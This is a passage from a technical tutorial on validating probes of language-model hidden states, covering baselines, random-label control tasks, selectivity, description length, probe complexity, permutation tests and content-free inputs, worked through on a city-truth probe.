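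A sentence-embedding baseline may itself contain factual knowledge, because an encoder trained on web text may have learned, for example, that Lyon is in France. If the baseline matches the probe's accuracy, the probe may be detecting wording, or both networks may have learned the fact. The problem gets worse when the baseline is a more capable language model. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama-3.3-70B with other language models that read the conversation and classified it. The probes did about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. That comparison helps someone choose a monitor, but it would not help show where the Lyon probe's accuracy comes from, because a model with 12 billion parameters has also learned where Lyon is.

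### The model's output uncertainty

The next baseline uses the trained model, but only its output. Before each word, a language model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures its uncertainty:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

An output-entropy baseline uses the entropy of the model's probabilities over possible answers. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and "Peru" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten countries, the entropy is 2.30 nats. These probabilities depend on what the model has learned, so this baseline does use the model's knowledge. Comparing it with a probe on the hidden states tests whether the probe finds anything that isn't already in the output.

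Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made this comparison on physics problems in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote four versions of each problem, differing only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They called a problem sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. They then used a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict, before the model answered, which of 135 problems were sensitive.

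| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine measurements combined, including entropy and prompt length | 0.705 |
| Entropy alone | 0.727 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.760 |
| Nine measurements plus hidden states | 0.772 |

The entropy baseline is "fitted", meaning that a classifier learned to make predictions from entropy using the same labels as the probe. Without this fitting, the probe would have had an unfair advantage.

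Mishra and colleagues compared predictors using a paired bootstrap. They drew 135 problems at random from the original 135, with repeats allowed, scored both predictors on that draw, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times to get an interval for the difference. Both predictors were scored on the same problems each time, so an unusually hard draw affected both. Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised AUROC by 0.067 (95% interval −0.001 to +0.137). The probe's AUROC alone exceeded that of entropy by 0.033 (interval −0.074 to +0.141).

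These intervals are consistent with no gain and with a substantial one. The 0.067 gain is probably an overestimate. The classifier that combined nine measurements did worse than entropy alone, which suggests that it overfitted its small training set. The probe's gain over entropy alone is 0.045. The probe's layer was also chosen as the best of 28, and the intervals don't account for that choice. If the study had compared the probe only with a baseline built from the prompt's words, it would have reported a lead of 0.11.

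### The same network with random weights

A text classifier can miss patterns that the structure of the network under study makes easy to find. To control for this, researchers randomize or shuffle the network's trained weights and fit the same probe to the resulting hidden states. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states as a few active features, also need this control because they can produce plausible features even from random networks.

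Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to. The probes' AUROCs were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. This rules out the network's structure and the probes' own learning as explanations for the perfect scores on that dataset. The probes could still be detecting how likely a statement is rather than whether it is true, since models also learn likelihood in training.

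Untrained networks score much higher on other properties. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of LSTMs, a type of network common before today's language models. Their simplest baseline gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent at the first layer, for different amounts of probe training data.

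| Share of training sentences | Most frequent label for the word | Random weights | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the random network came within three points of the trained one. It did so because random layers preserve the identity of words. An untrained network gives each word $v$ its own random vector $e_v$. If a dataset has 1,000 different words and each vector has 4,096 numbers, the vectors are linearly independent, so for any list of scores $c_v$ there are weights $w$ with

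$$w\cdot e_v=c_v\quad\text{for every word }v$$

A linear probe on a random network can give each word any score, as a bag-of-words classifier does. Later layers mix in the surrounding words, so with enough labels the probe can also memorise which words in which contexts are nouns. With 1% of the data, the probe has too few examples to do this, and the random network performs worse than the simple word baseline.

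Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The random networks did better at this than every trained network, so the trained networks' lead in labelling parts of speech can't come from keeping a better record of the words. Probes on the trained networks also needed far less data, so comparing trained and random networks at several amounts of probe training data is more informative than comparing them only at the largest.

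Memorising words should not help with the Lyon probe if all statements about Lyon are in the test set. The hidden states of a random network may encode that a sentence contains "Lyon" and "France", but the probe has to learn from training labels whether that pairing is correct, and it has no such labels for Lyon. A high score from a random network would therefore suggest a leak.

A probe trained on a random network can also score below 50% on a small balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention Peru and five are true. If a random split puts four true and two false statements in the training set, one true and three false statements remain for testing. A probe that learns to associate Peru with "true" gets three of those four wrong. Balancing the training and test sets separately prevents this.

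### When other facts give the answer away

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found that facts about other things, such as other people's birthplaces, often help in guessing a fact like Dante's birthplace. The paper studied LAMA, a benchmark that tests BERT with sentences such as "Dante was born in", followed by a blank. Its method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words around the name with vectors trained on a separate set of facts, while BERT's weights stay fixed. Hand-written prompts recovered 31.1% of the facts, and OptiPrompt recovered 48.6%. The trained vectors act as a probe, so they could have learned some answers from the training facts.

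Zhong and colleagues first tried two classifiers that had only the training facts. The first always gave the most common answer for a relation and was right 17.3% of the time, partly because the data are lopsided. For the continent relation, for example, 72% of the answers are Antarctica. The second also used the words in the subject's name and reached 24.6%. Its accuracy on the "member of" relation was 59.6%, up from 2.2% for the first classifier, apparently because it learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. On manufacturers it reached 62.0%, helped by names such as "Chevrolet Impala" that contain the answer.

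OptiPrompt still produced 19.9% of the facts when trained on a BERT with random weights, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same test set. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers came from OptiPrompt getting it to output the most common answer for the relation.

Subtracting the random network's 19.9 from the trained BERT's 50.8 can overstate BERT's knowledge, because a random network can understate what a method learns from its training data. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for prompts made of real words, recovered none of the facts from the random BERT. On the trained BERT, it found prompts that gave the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. AutoPrompt had exploited the training facts, but the control did not detect this because the random network was too hard to steer.

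Zhong and colleagues therefore also divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if any of three models could predict it: the name-based classifier, a fine-tuned BERT with random weights throughout, or a fine-tuned BERT with random word vectors.

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

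Training the prompts improved results by 34 points on easy facts and about nine on hard ones. The gain on hard facts is better evidence that the prompts retrieved more knowledge from BERT, although a better classifier might predict some of those facts too. BERT may also know some of the easy facts. The hand-written prompts, which had no training facts to learn from, also did better on easy facts than on hard ones.

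The same division works for the Lyon probe. After fitting the baselines, the researcher scores the probe separately on the statements the baselines got wrong. If the probe does well on those statements, the baselines can't explain its success there.

### Error in the baseline itself

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect whether a benchmark's questions had been in a model's training data. A probe can try to separate the suspect questions from a reference set that the model has not seen. But if the reference questions are newer, a classifier without access to the model can separate the two sets by topic and style. Braun therefore counted only excess separability, the probe's advantage over a classifier that uses a declared list of text features. This baseline is an estimate, so subtracting it adds its error to the result.

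In simulations with no contamination, a test based on the size of this excess gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the analyst's control set. Braun switched to comparing layers. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $B$ is the text baseline, then for any weights $c_\ell$ that sum to zero,

$$\sum_\ell c_\ell\,(A_\ell-B)=\sum_\ell c_\ell A_\ell$$

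The baseline cancels, leaving the change in accuracy with depth. This worked in simulation, but in real models, differences in wording are also easier to decode at some layers than at others, by up to 29 accuracy points in one comparison. Braun had to estimate that pattern from a placebo comparison and subtract it. The estimate changed with the random split, and its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the shuffled-label results used for the significance test. Accounting for this extra variation raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reported no verdict.

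Researchers who report a probe's margin over a baseline should repeat the comparison on several data splits, refitting both the probe and the baseline each time.

### What a tie means

If a probe ties with a text baseline, its score is no evidence that the model knows the facts, though the model may still know them. Garg's text classifiers were nearly perfect on the number comparisons, so a probe could hardly do better, however much the model knew. A harder test set, where the wording no longer reveals the answer, would fix this. If the interval around the difference is wide, as in the physics study, the researcher needs more items before calling the result a tie.

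Two classifiers can also perform similarly while using different information. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations that their probe was least sure about to a second classifier that read the text, then averaged the two scores. The combination beat either classifier alone, even when the text classifier was weaker than the probe, so the two made different mistakes. Comparing a classifier fitted to the text features with one fitted to the text features plus the hidden states tests whether the hidden states add information that the text features lack.

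A tie with a random network is a worse result for a probe than a tie with output uncertainty, because it means the probe has found nothing that depends on the model's training. If a correctness probe ties with output uncertainty, the model's knowledge may already show in how confidently it answers, in which case the hidden states are unnecessary for predicting errors.

If a probe beats every baseline, the trained hidden states contributed something the baselines lacked. For the Lyon probe, this could be the location of Lyon or general information about which words tend to occur together. A model with random weights lacks both, so comparing against it can't show which one the probe used. A closer comparison would use a model with the same general training but without the particular fact in its training data.

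## Random-label controls and probe selectivity

The baselines above keep the real labels and remove what the model learned. A random-label control instead keeps the trained model's hidden states and replaces the real labels with random ones, which no model could have learned. If the same probe can still predict the random labels, it has learned them from its own training examples, and it may have learned the real labels the same way.

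### Hewitt and Liang's control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed this control for probes that label each word's part of speech. They read hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, and took the correct labels from a corpus with 45 tags, such as adjective and singular noun. The control has four steps:

1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely to come up than rare ones.
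2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can learn the random tags even though ELMo can't have learned them, because words recur. If the probe recognises "dog" from the hidden state, it can memorise the word's tag in training and repeat it on the test sentences. The table shows percent accuracy at ELMo's first layer for a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer.

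| Probe | Settings | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | Default (1,000 hidden units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | Weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the two probes tagged parts of speech equally well, but the MLP also got 92.8% of the random tags right. Its 97.3% on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 12 on random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not make the MLP more selective. Training on fewer sentences and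 penalising large weights did, though only at some settings. Closing the gap between training and test accuracy isn't enough to make a probe selective, because the same words occur in both sets, so a memorised tag works equally well in either.

Selectivity does not show how much of a probe's score comes from knowledge and how much from memorisation. The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags doesn't mean that 71 of its 97 points on real tags came from memorised words, because a probe that could memorise may have had an easier cue on the real tags. The MLP does seem to have combined cues in ways that the linear probe could not. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined separate signals for "proper noun" and "plural".

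The control also changed how they compared layers. The table adds an untrained network, which applies random weights to ELMo's context-free word vectors.

| Hidden states | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

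Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, as several earlier studies had found. But they also memorise more random tags from the first layer, so its higher accuracy may come from easier access to the words themselves. In a companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt wrote that the selectivity results reopen the question but do not confirm this explanation. The MLP predicts real tags no more accurately from the second layer than from the untrained network, but its random-tag accuracy is 88.2% on the second layer and 95.5% on the untrained network. On the second layer, it therefore probably gets the real tags partly from something other than word identity.

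### Random labels on items that never recur

Many later studies give each item its own random label. For the Lyon probe, that would mean tossing a coin for every statement. The control probe then scores about 50% on new statements however powerful it is, because nothing in the training set predicts a fresh coin toss. If $\hat y$ is the probe's answer to a test statement and $\tilde y$ is its random label,

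$$P(\hat y=\tilde y)=\tfrac12P(\hat y=1)+\tfrac12P(\hat y=0)=\tfrac12$$

If no probe can predict the control's random binary labels on held-out examples better than chance, selectivity is just accuracy minus one half. A probe that could memorise every training label then gets the same control score as one that could memorise none.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes to classify sets of documents as sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. Their best probes were right 91% of the time on new questions. With randomised labels, accuracy averaged 33.2%, with a spread of 1.3 points, which is chance level for three classes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question a random letter from A to D, and takes selectivity above 25 points as evidence that the result is not an artefact of the probe. If the test questions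 are new, the control score is about 25% by construction, so selectivity above 25 points only means that the probe was right more than half the time.

Summaries of the method can lead to this mistake. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task as assigning random labels "to inputs", without mentioning that a word keeps the same label each time it recurs.

Item-level shuffling is still useful for measuring how much a probe can memorise, based on its training score. This is why Azaria and Mitchell's 62.5% on shuffled training labels was informative. Repeating the shuffle many times also provides the basis for a permutation test.

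Unbalanced classes also limit selectivity. If 70% of items have the same label, a probe trained on shuffled labels can score 70% by always predicting that label, which leaves at most 30 points of selectivity. *ChronoLens* (2026), which probes for tense, policy topic and subordinate clauses in several languages, reports the majority-class share with accuracy and selectivity so that readers can see whether low selectivity comes from the class balance.

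### A control for the city statements

A random label is informative only if it is attached to something that occurs in both training and test items and could help with the real task. Suppose a researcher has 400 cities, pairs each with its own country and one other country, and writes each pair in three wordings, such as "Lyon is in France" and "France is the country where Lyon is located". The accuracies below are invented.

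| Test items | Random label attached to | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same cities | Each statement | 96 | 50 | 46 |
| New wording, same cities | Each city–country pair | 96 | 88 | 8 |
| New cities | Each city–country pair | 91 | 50 | 41 |
| New cities | Each country | 91 | 97 | −6 |

The first two rows describe the same probe, with the same score on the real labels. The probe appears highly selective when each statement gets its own random label. But assigning one random label to each pair, and keeping it across all three wordings, shows that the probe can memorise that "Lyon" with "France" means "true" and apply that to a new sentence. It could have reached its 96% on the real labels in the same way.

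Splitting by city removes this opportunity because no test pair appears in training. The control score then falls to 50% by construction, so the selectivity of 41 points adds no evidence beyond the probe's 91% score.

In the last row, the countries recur, and the probe easily learns their random labels. The negative selectivity is harmless because the dataset is balanced. France appears equally often in true and false statements, so a memorised label for "France" would be right only half the time. In the lopsided dataset described earlier, France appeared in 40 true statements and about five false ones. Memorising "true" for France would be right 89% of the time there, so a high control score would be a warning.

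Other probes need random labels assigned to other recurring units. For a probe that predicts a city's country from activations at the city's name, each city can get one random country, with different sentences about the city in training and test. If the test cities are new, random countries can be assigned to name endings such as "-ville" instead, to test whether the probe could learn from spelling. For a correctness probe, the natural unit is the relation, because a model may answer most questions about capitals correctly and most questions about inventors wrongly. The number of units also matters because almost any probe can memorise random labels for two templates, and a perfect control score then gives little information about its capacity.

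### Position controls and negative selectivity

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copies a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a second run that must answer immediately, and labels the state by whether that run answers correctly. The same positions recur across examples, and earlier states lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning a state is.

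The study uses two controls. The "origin" control assigns each position its own random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This keeps each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. The within-position control is more useful because it measures how much position helps with the real labels, whereas the origin control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary ones. All 50 probes, across two models, beat their within-position controls. One probe, for a causal-judgement task on Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.021 below its origin control, but its AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance.

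Selectivity can also be negative when a probe has detected real information about a property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models for 12 properties. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two of the properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on grammatically, and its depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, while the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. The probes trained on the real labels still improved as the models trained, and selectivity rose too.

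The same study contains the opposite distortion. Some of its probes predicted how common a word, pair or triple is in text. None of these items appeared in both training and test, so the control probes had to do badly. Their $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was below zero, so they did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. Readers can catch both problems only if researchers publish the real and control scores along with the difference.

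As a simpler check on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, Wang and colleagues also predicted each label from the last word before the verb, using that word's most common true label in training. This was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the majority class. Used alongside random labels, which show how much a probe could memorise, a lookup like this shows how much memorising would help.

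### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question behind control tasks. They argued that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. A probe's average prediction loss is an upper bound on $H(T\mid R)$, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate, and there is no reason to prefer a simple one. On this view, learning the task is no different from extracting the information.

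As Garg notes, hidden states can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, they contain the same amount. Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned, because even the hidden states of a model that has never encountered Lyon contain the answer in this sense. Hewitt's blog post gives the example of a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

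Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the hidden state with a reduced version of it. A control function $c$ removes some of the content, and the gain is the information lost:

$$G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R))=H(T\mid c(R))-H(T\mid R)$$

One control function replaces each hidden state with a context-free vector for the word. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations, their estimate was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

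For the city statements, the gain depends on what $c$ keeps. If it keeps only the country's name, the balanced dataset leaves $c(R)$ with no information about truth, and the gain is all the information about truth in the hidden state. If it also keeps the city's name, the pair determines the label and the gain is zero, whatever geography the model has learned. Training instead changes how easily a probe can extract the answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for mathematics problems, where the question already determines the answer. It uses predictive $\mathcal V$-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. Unlike mutual information, this measure can increase as a model processes its input.

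Control tasks and control functions turn out to be close relatives. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared the two as ways of choosing a probe, with prediction loss in place of accuracy. The two criteria have the same error, apart from terms that don't affect the comparison, and they agreed in experiments. For control functions, the error is

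$$\Delta=\mathrm{KL}(p\parallel q)-\mathrm{KL}(p_c\parallel q_c)$$

where each KL term measures how far the probe's predictions ($q$ or $q_c$) are from the true label probabilities ($p$ or $p_c$), with the subscript marking the control. The error is small when the probe fits both tasks about equally well. If it fits the control badly, because of poor training settings for example, the estimated gain is too high. Researchers should therefore tune the control probe as carefully as the real one.

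### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) directly measures how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Fewer bits are needed when the labels are easy to predict from them.

In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe at first, so the first $t_1$ labels cost the full $\log_2K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The more probability the probe gives to the correct labels, the fewer bits they cost:

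$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the hidden states and labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after $i$ blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on those labels.

This example uses 1,000 statements about cities and two hypothetical models. Encoding the statements' labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. The percentages are the typical probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

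| Statements sent | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 80% | 32 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 90% | 30 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–1,000 | 95% | 44 | 95% | 44 |
| Total | | 207 | | 392 |

Both probes end up equally good, but model B's labels take almost twice as many bits to encode because its probe needed more examples. Zhang and Bowman found the same kind of difference between trained and random networks when they reduced the probe's training data. A description-length score reflects this difference.

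The variational version charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\parallel\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand and $\beta$ is the one the probe learns. A probe that needs many precisely set weights costs more to send. Voita and Titov found that the two versions agree, and the online one needs only ordinary probes trained on growing subsets of the data.

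They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large two-hidden-layer MLP. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, selectivity is negative, yet the real tags take fewer bits. The layers also rank differently under the two measures. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, where the random tags are hardest to learn, but the real tags are easiest to learn at layer 1. Comparing the description lengths of the real labels is the better way to find the layer where a property is most accessible.

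Description length is as vulnerable as accuracy to differences in wording. If true statements are shorter than false ones, the labels will take few bits to send for that reason. The random labels used for comparison must also still be assigned to a unit that recurs across examples, because no probe can compress independent coin tosses.

### How complex should the probe be?

On balanced city statements, success means something different for a linear probe than for an MLP. Suppose a model's hidden state encodes that Lyon is in France and, separately, that the sentence names France, but the model hasn't computed whether the two countries match. An MLP can combine these signals and a linear probe can't, as with length and the appended word in the four-class design. The MLP's success would therefore show that the model encodes the city's country, while a linear probe's success suggests that the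 model has already computed whether the statement is true, or something correlated with truth.

Recent studies of truth and hallucination find that linear probes usually suffice. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of correct and incorrect responses. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.952, and an MLP with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of it in all nine model-dataset combinations. The penalty mattered more than the architecture, since logistic regression without the penalty scored 0.928. The difference-of-means direction alone scored 0.834.

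In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), MLP and linear probes differed by at most 0.01 AUROC across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because every probe scored at least 0.997 on one of the four datasets. The largest gap was on the hardest dataset, where the MLP did better.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) leaves more room for linear and MLP probes to differ. It compares them 18 times, across three models, two token positions and text in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The MLP did better in 10 comparisons, by at most 0.030. It did worse in eight, and for Mistral on Hinglish its AUROC was 0.699 against the linear probe's 0.893. An MLP can reproduce any linear boundary, so a drop like that comes from how the probe was trained and isn't evidence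 about the hidden states.

Nonlinear probes are sometimes more accurate. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word another word depends on, an MLP was right 92.3% of the time and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. The MLP scored 93.0% on the random-label version of the task, so its lead may come from capacity. But after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers still led by 92.8% to 91.0%, and they concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some syntactic information.

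Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, use an MLP to judge each token of a model's own free text, and Lee and colleagues cite them as finding that the MLP beats a linear probe. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the setting, because their own datasets supply the responses and their probes judge each one as a whole. In a pilot they ran, a probe for supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the difference-of-means direction from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model generated. This shows that the direction changes between settings, but not that free text needs a nonlinear probe.

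Another explanation is that tokens recur, so an MLP that judges single tokens could memorise which names, dates and numbers are often wrong, as Hewitt and Liang's MLP memorised tags. Training both kinds of probe to predict a random label assigned to each word would measure how much they can memorise.

A reasonable default is a linear probe with a weight penalty chosen on separate data. If an MLP does better, the researcher should run a control with recurring labels on both probes and check whether the MLP still does better with a much smaller hidden layer.

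### Permutation tests

A control task measures what a probe could memorise. A permutation test asks whether a score could have arisen by chance if the hidden states had no relation to the labels. The researcher shuffles the labels $B$ times, refits the probe each time, and counts how often a shuffled score $s_b$ matches or beats the real score $s$:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:s_b\ge s\}}{B+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With 10 it is 1/11, or about 0.09, so 10 shuffles are enough to describe a baseline but not to claim significance at the usual 0.05 level.

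Each shuffle has to keep related statements together. The 2,400 city statements come from only 400 cities, and the three wordings of a pair have similar hidden states. Shuffling the statements individually would break up these groups, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and the p-values would be too small. The researcher should toss a coin for each city and, on heads, swap the labels of its true and false pairs in all three wordings. In the four-class design for correctness probes, all copies of a question should likewise move together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this principle to models that process sequences step by step, exchanging the labels of whole sequences so that every position keeps its usual mix of labels. On a bracket-matching task, its control probes scored about 24%, the score expected from position alone, and the real probes scored 100%.

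The result also depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. The average score across shuffles is still at chance, but single shuffles can land far from it. If true and false statements form two separate clusters, a probe fitted to meaningless labels still has some direction, and that direction may happen to rank one cluster above the other. One shuffle might then give an AUROC of 0.8 and the next 0.2. Shuffling the labels of the whole dataset before splitting it avoids this, because the test labels no longer follow the clusters, but both methods need more than one shuffled run.

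The researcher has to choose both the layer and the weight penalty again for each shuffle of the labels. Computing a difference of means with the same shuffled labels produces content-free directions, which serve as controls for directions found with the real labels.

A small p-value rules out only chance as an explanation for the probe's score. A bag-of-words classifier on an unbalanced dataset would also get a small p-value, so the baselines are still needed. A full report gives the score on the real labels with its interval, the number of shuffles, the unit shuffled, the steps repeated for each shuffle, and the mean and upper range of the shuffled scores. For the Lyon probe, with invented numbers, it might read: "The probe's AUROC was 0.91 on new cities (95% interval 0.88 to 0.94). In 999 shuffles, with labels swapped within cities and the layer chosen again each time, the mean AUROC was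 0.53 and the 95th percentile was 0.58 (p = 0.001)."

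## Testing a probe on inputs that contain no relevant fact

Training a probe on random labels shows what it can learn without help from the model's knowledge, but not how the finished probe behaves on text unlike its training data. Researchers test this by running the probe on content-free inputs, which for the Lyon probe are texts that make no true or false claim about where a real city is. For example, the probe still returns a score for "Where is Lyon?", although the question makes no such claim.

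The earlier two-number example of a difference-of-means probe shows why. Its direction was (2, −1), and the average true statement scored 5 and the average false one 0. Suppose a string of random words has the hidden state (6, 7). It scores 2×6 − 1×7 = 5, the same as the average true statement, although (6, 7) is far from both the true average (3, 1) and the false average (1, 2). In general,

$$d\cdot(h+v)=d\cdot h\quad\text{whenever}\quad d\cdot v=0$$

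so a hidden state can move any distance at right angles to the direction without changing its score. Logistic regression has the same weakness. Its probabilities for "true" and "false" always sum to one, so it has no way to output "no claim here". A state far enough out on the true side gets a probability near 1 even if it resembles nothing in the training set.

Accuracy means nothing on these inputs because neither verdict is right. Researchers can instead measure where the inputs fall between the two classes:

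$$z(h)=\frac{s(h)-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ are the average scores of held-out true and false statements. An input has $z=0$ if its score equals the average for false statements, and $z=1$ if it equals the average for true ones.

Researchers can also check whether the probe separates inputs that contain no relevant fact from one another. If it does, the result is more damaging, because the probe can't be detecting a difference in truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* ran this check in its ally–rival game, where instruction and truth can coincide completely in the training data. It inserted responses that stated no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes on those responses still told the two instructions apart, so a high AUROC for distinguishing the instructions does not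 by itself show that a probe detects lies.

### A graded set for the city probe

A useful set runs from text that looks nothing like the training statements to text that differs from them only in lacking the fact.

| Input | Example | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | "lamp of seventeen quickly the." | The cutoff is in the wrong place for unfamiliar states, or the probe responds to length or punctuation |
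| Questions and commands | "Where is Lyon?", "Write a poem about France." | The probe responds to the topic without any assertion |
| Fiction | "Gotham City is in New Jersey." | The probe responds to words that often occur together |
| Invented cities, same template | "Norminsk is in France." | The probe responds to the template, the country or the sound of the name |
| Real cities, claim removed | "The city of Lyon is in" | The probe responds to the city itself, for example to its fame |

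Each row needs a few hundred examples, tested with the same prompt format, layer and token position as the real statements. A fragment such as "The city of Lyon is in" has no full stop, so the researcher should add complete sentences such as "This is the city of Lyon."

Pairing each invented city with several real countries allows a finer test. If "Norminsk is in France" outscores "Norminsk is in Peru", and other invented cities show the same gap, the probe is responding to the country. If Norminsk scores highest with Belarus, whose capital is Minsk, the probe may be responding to how well the name fits. For real cities, subtracting the score of the sentence without the country from the score of the full sentence shows how much the country added.

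### Statements that are neither true nor false

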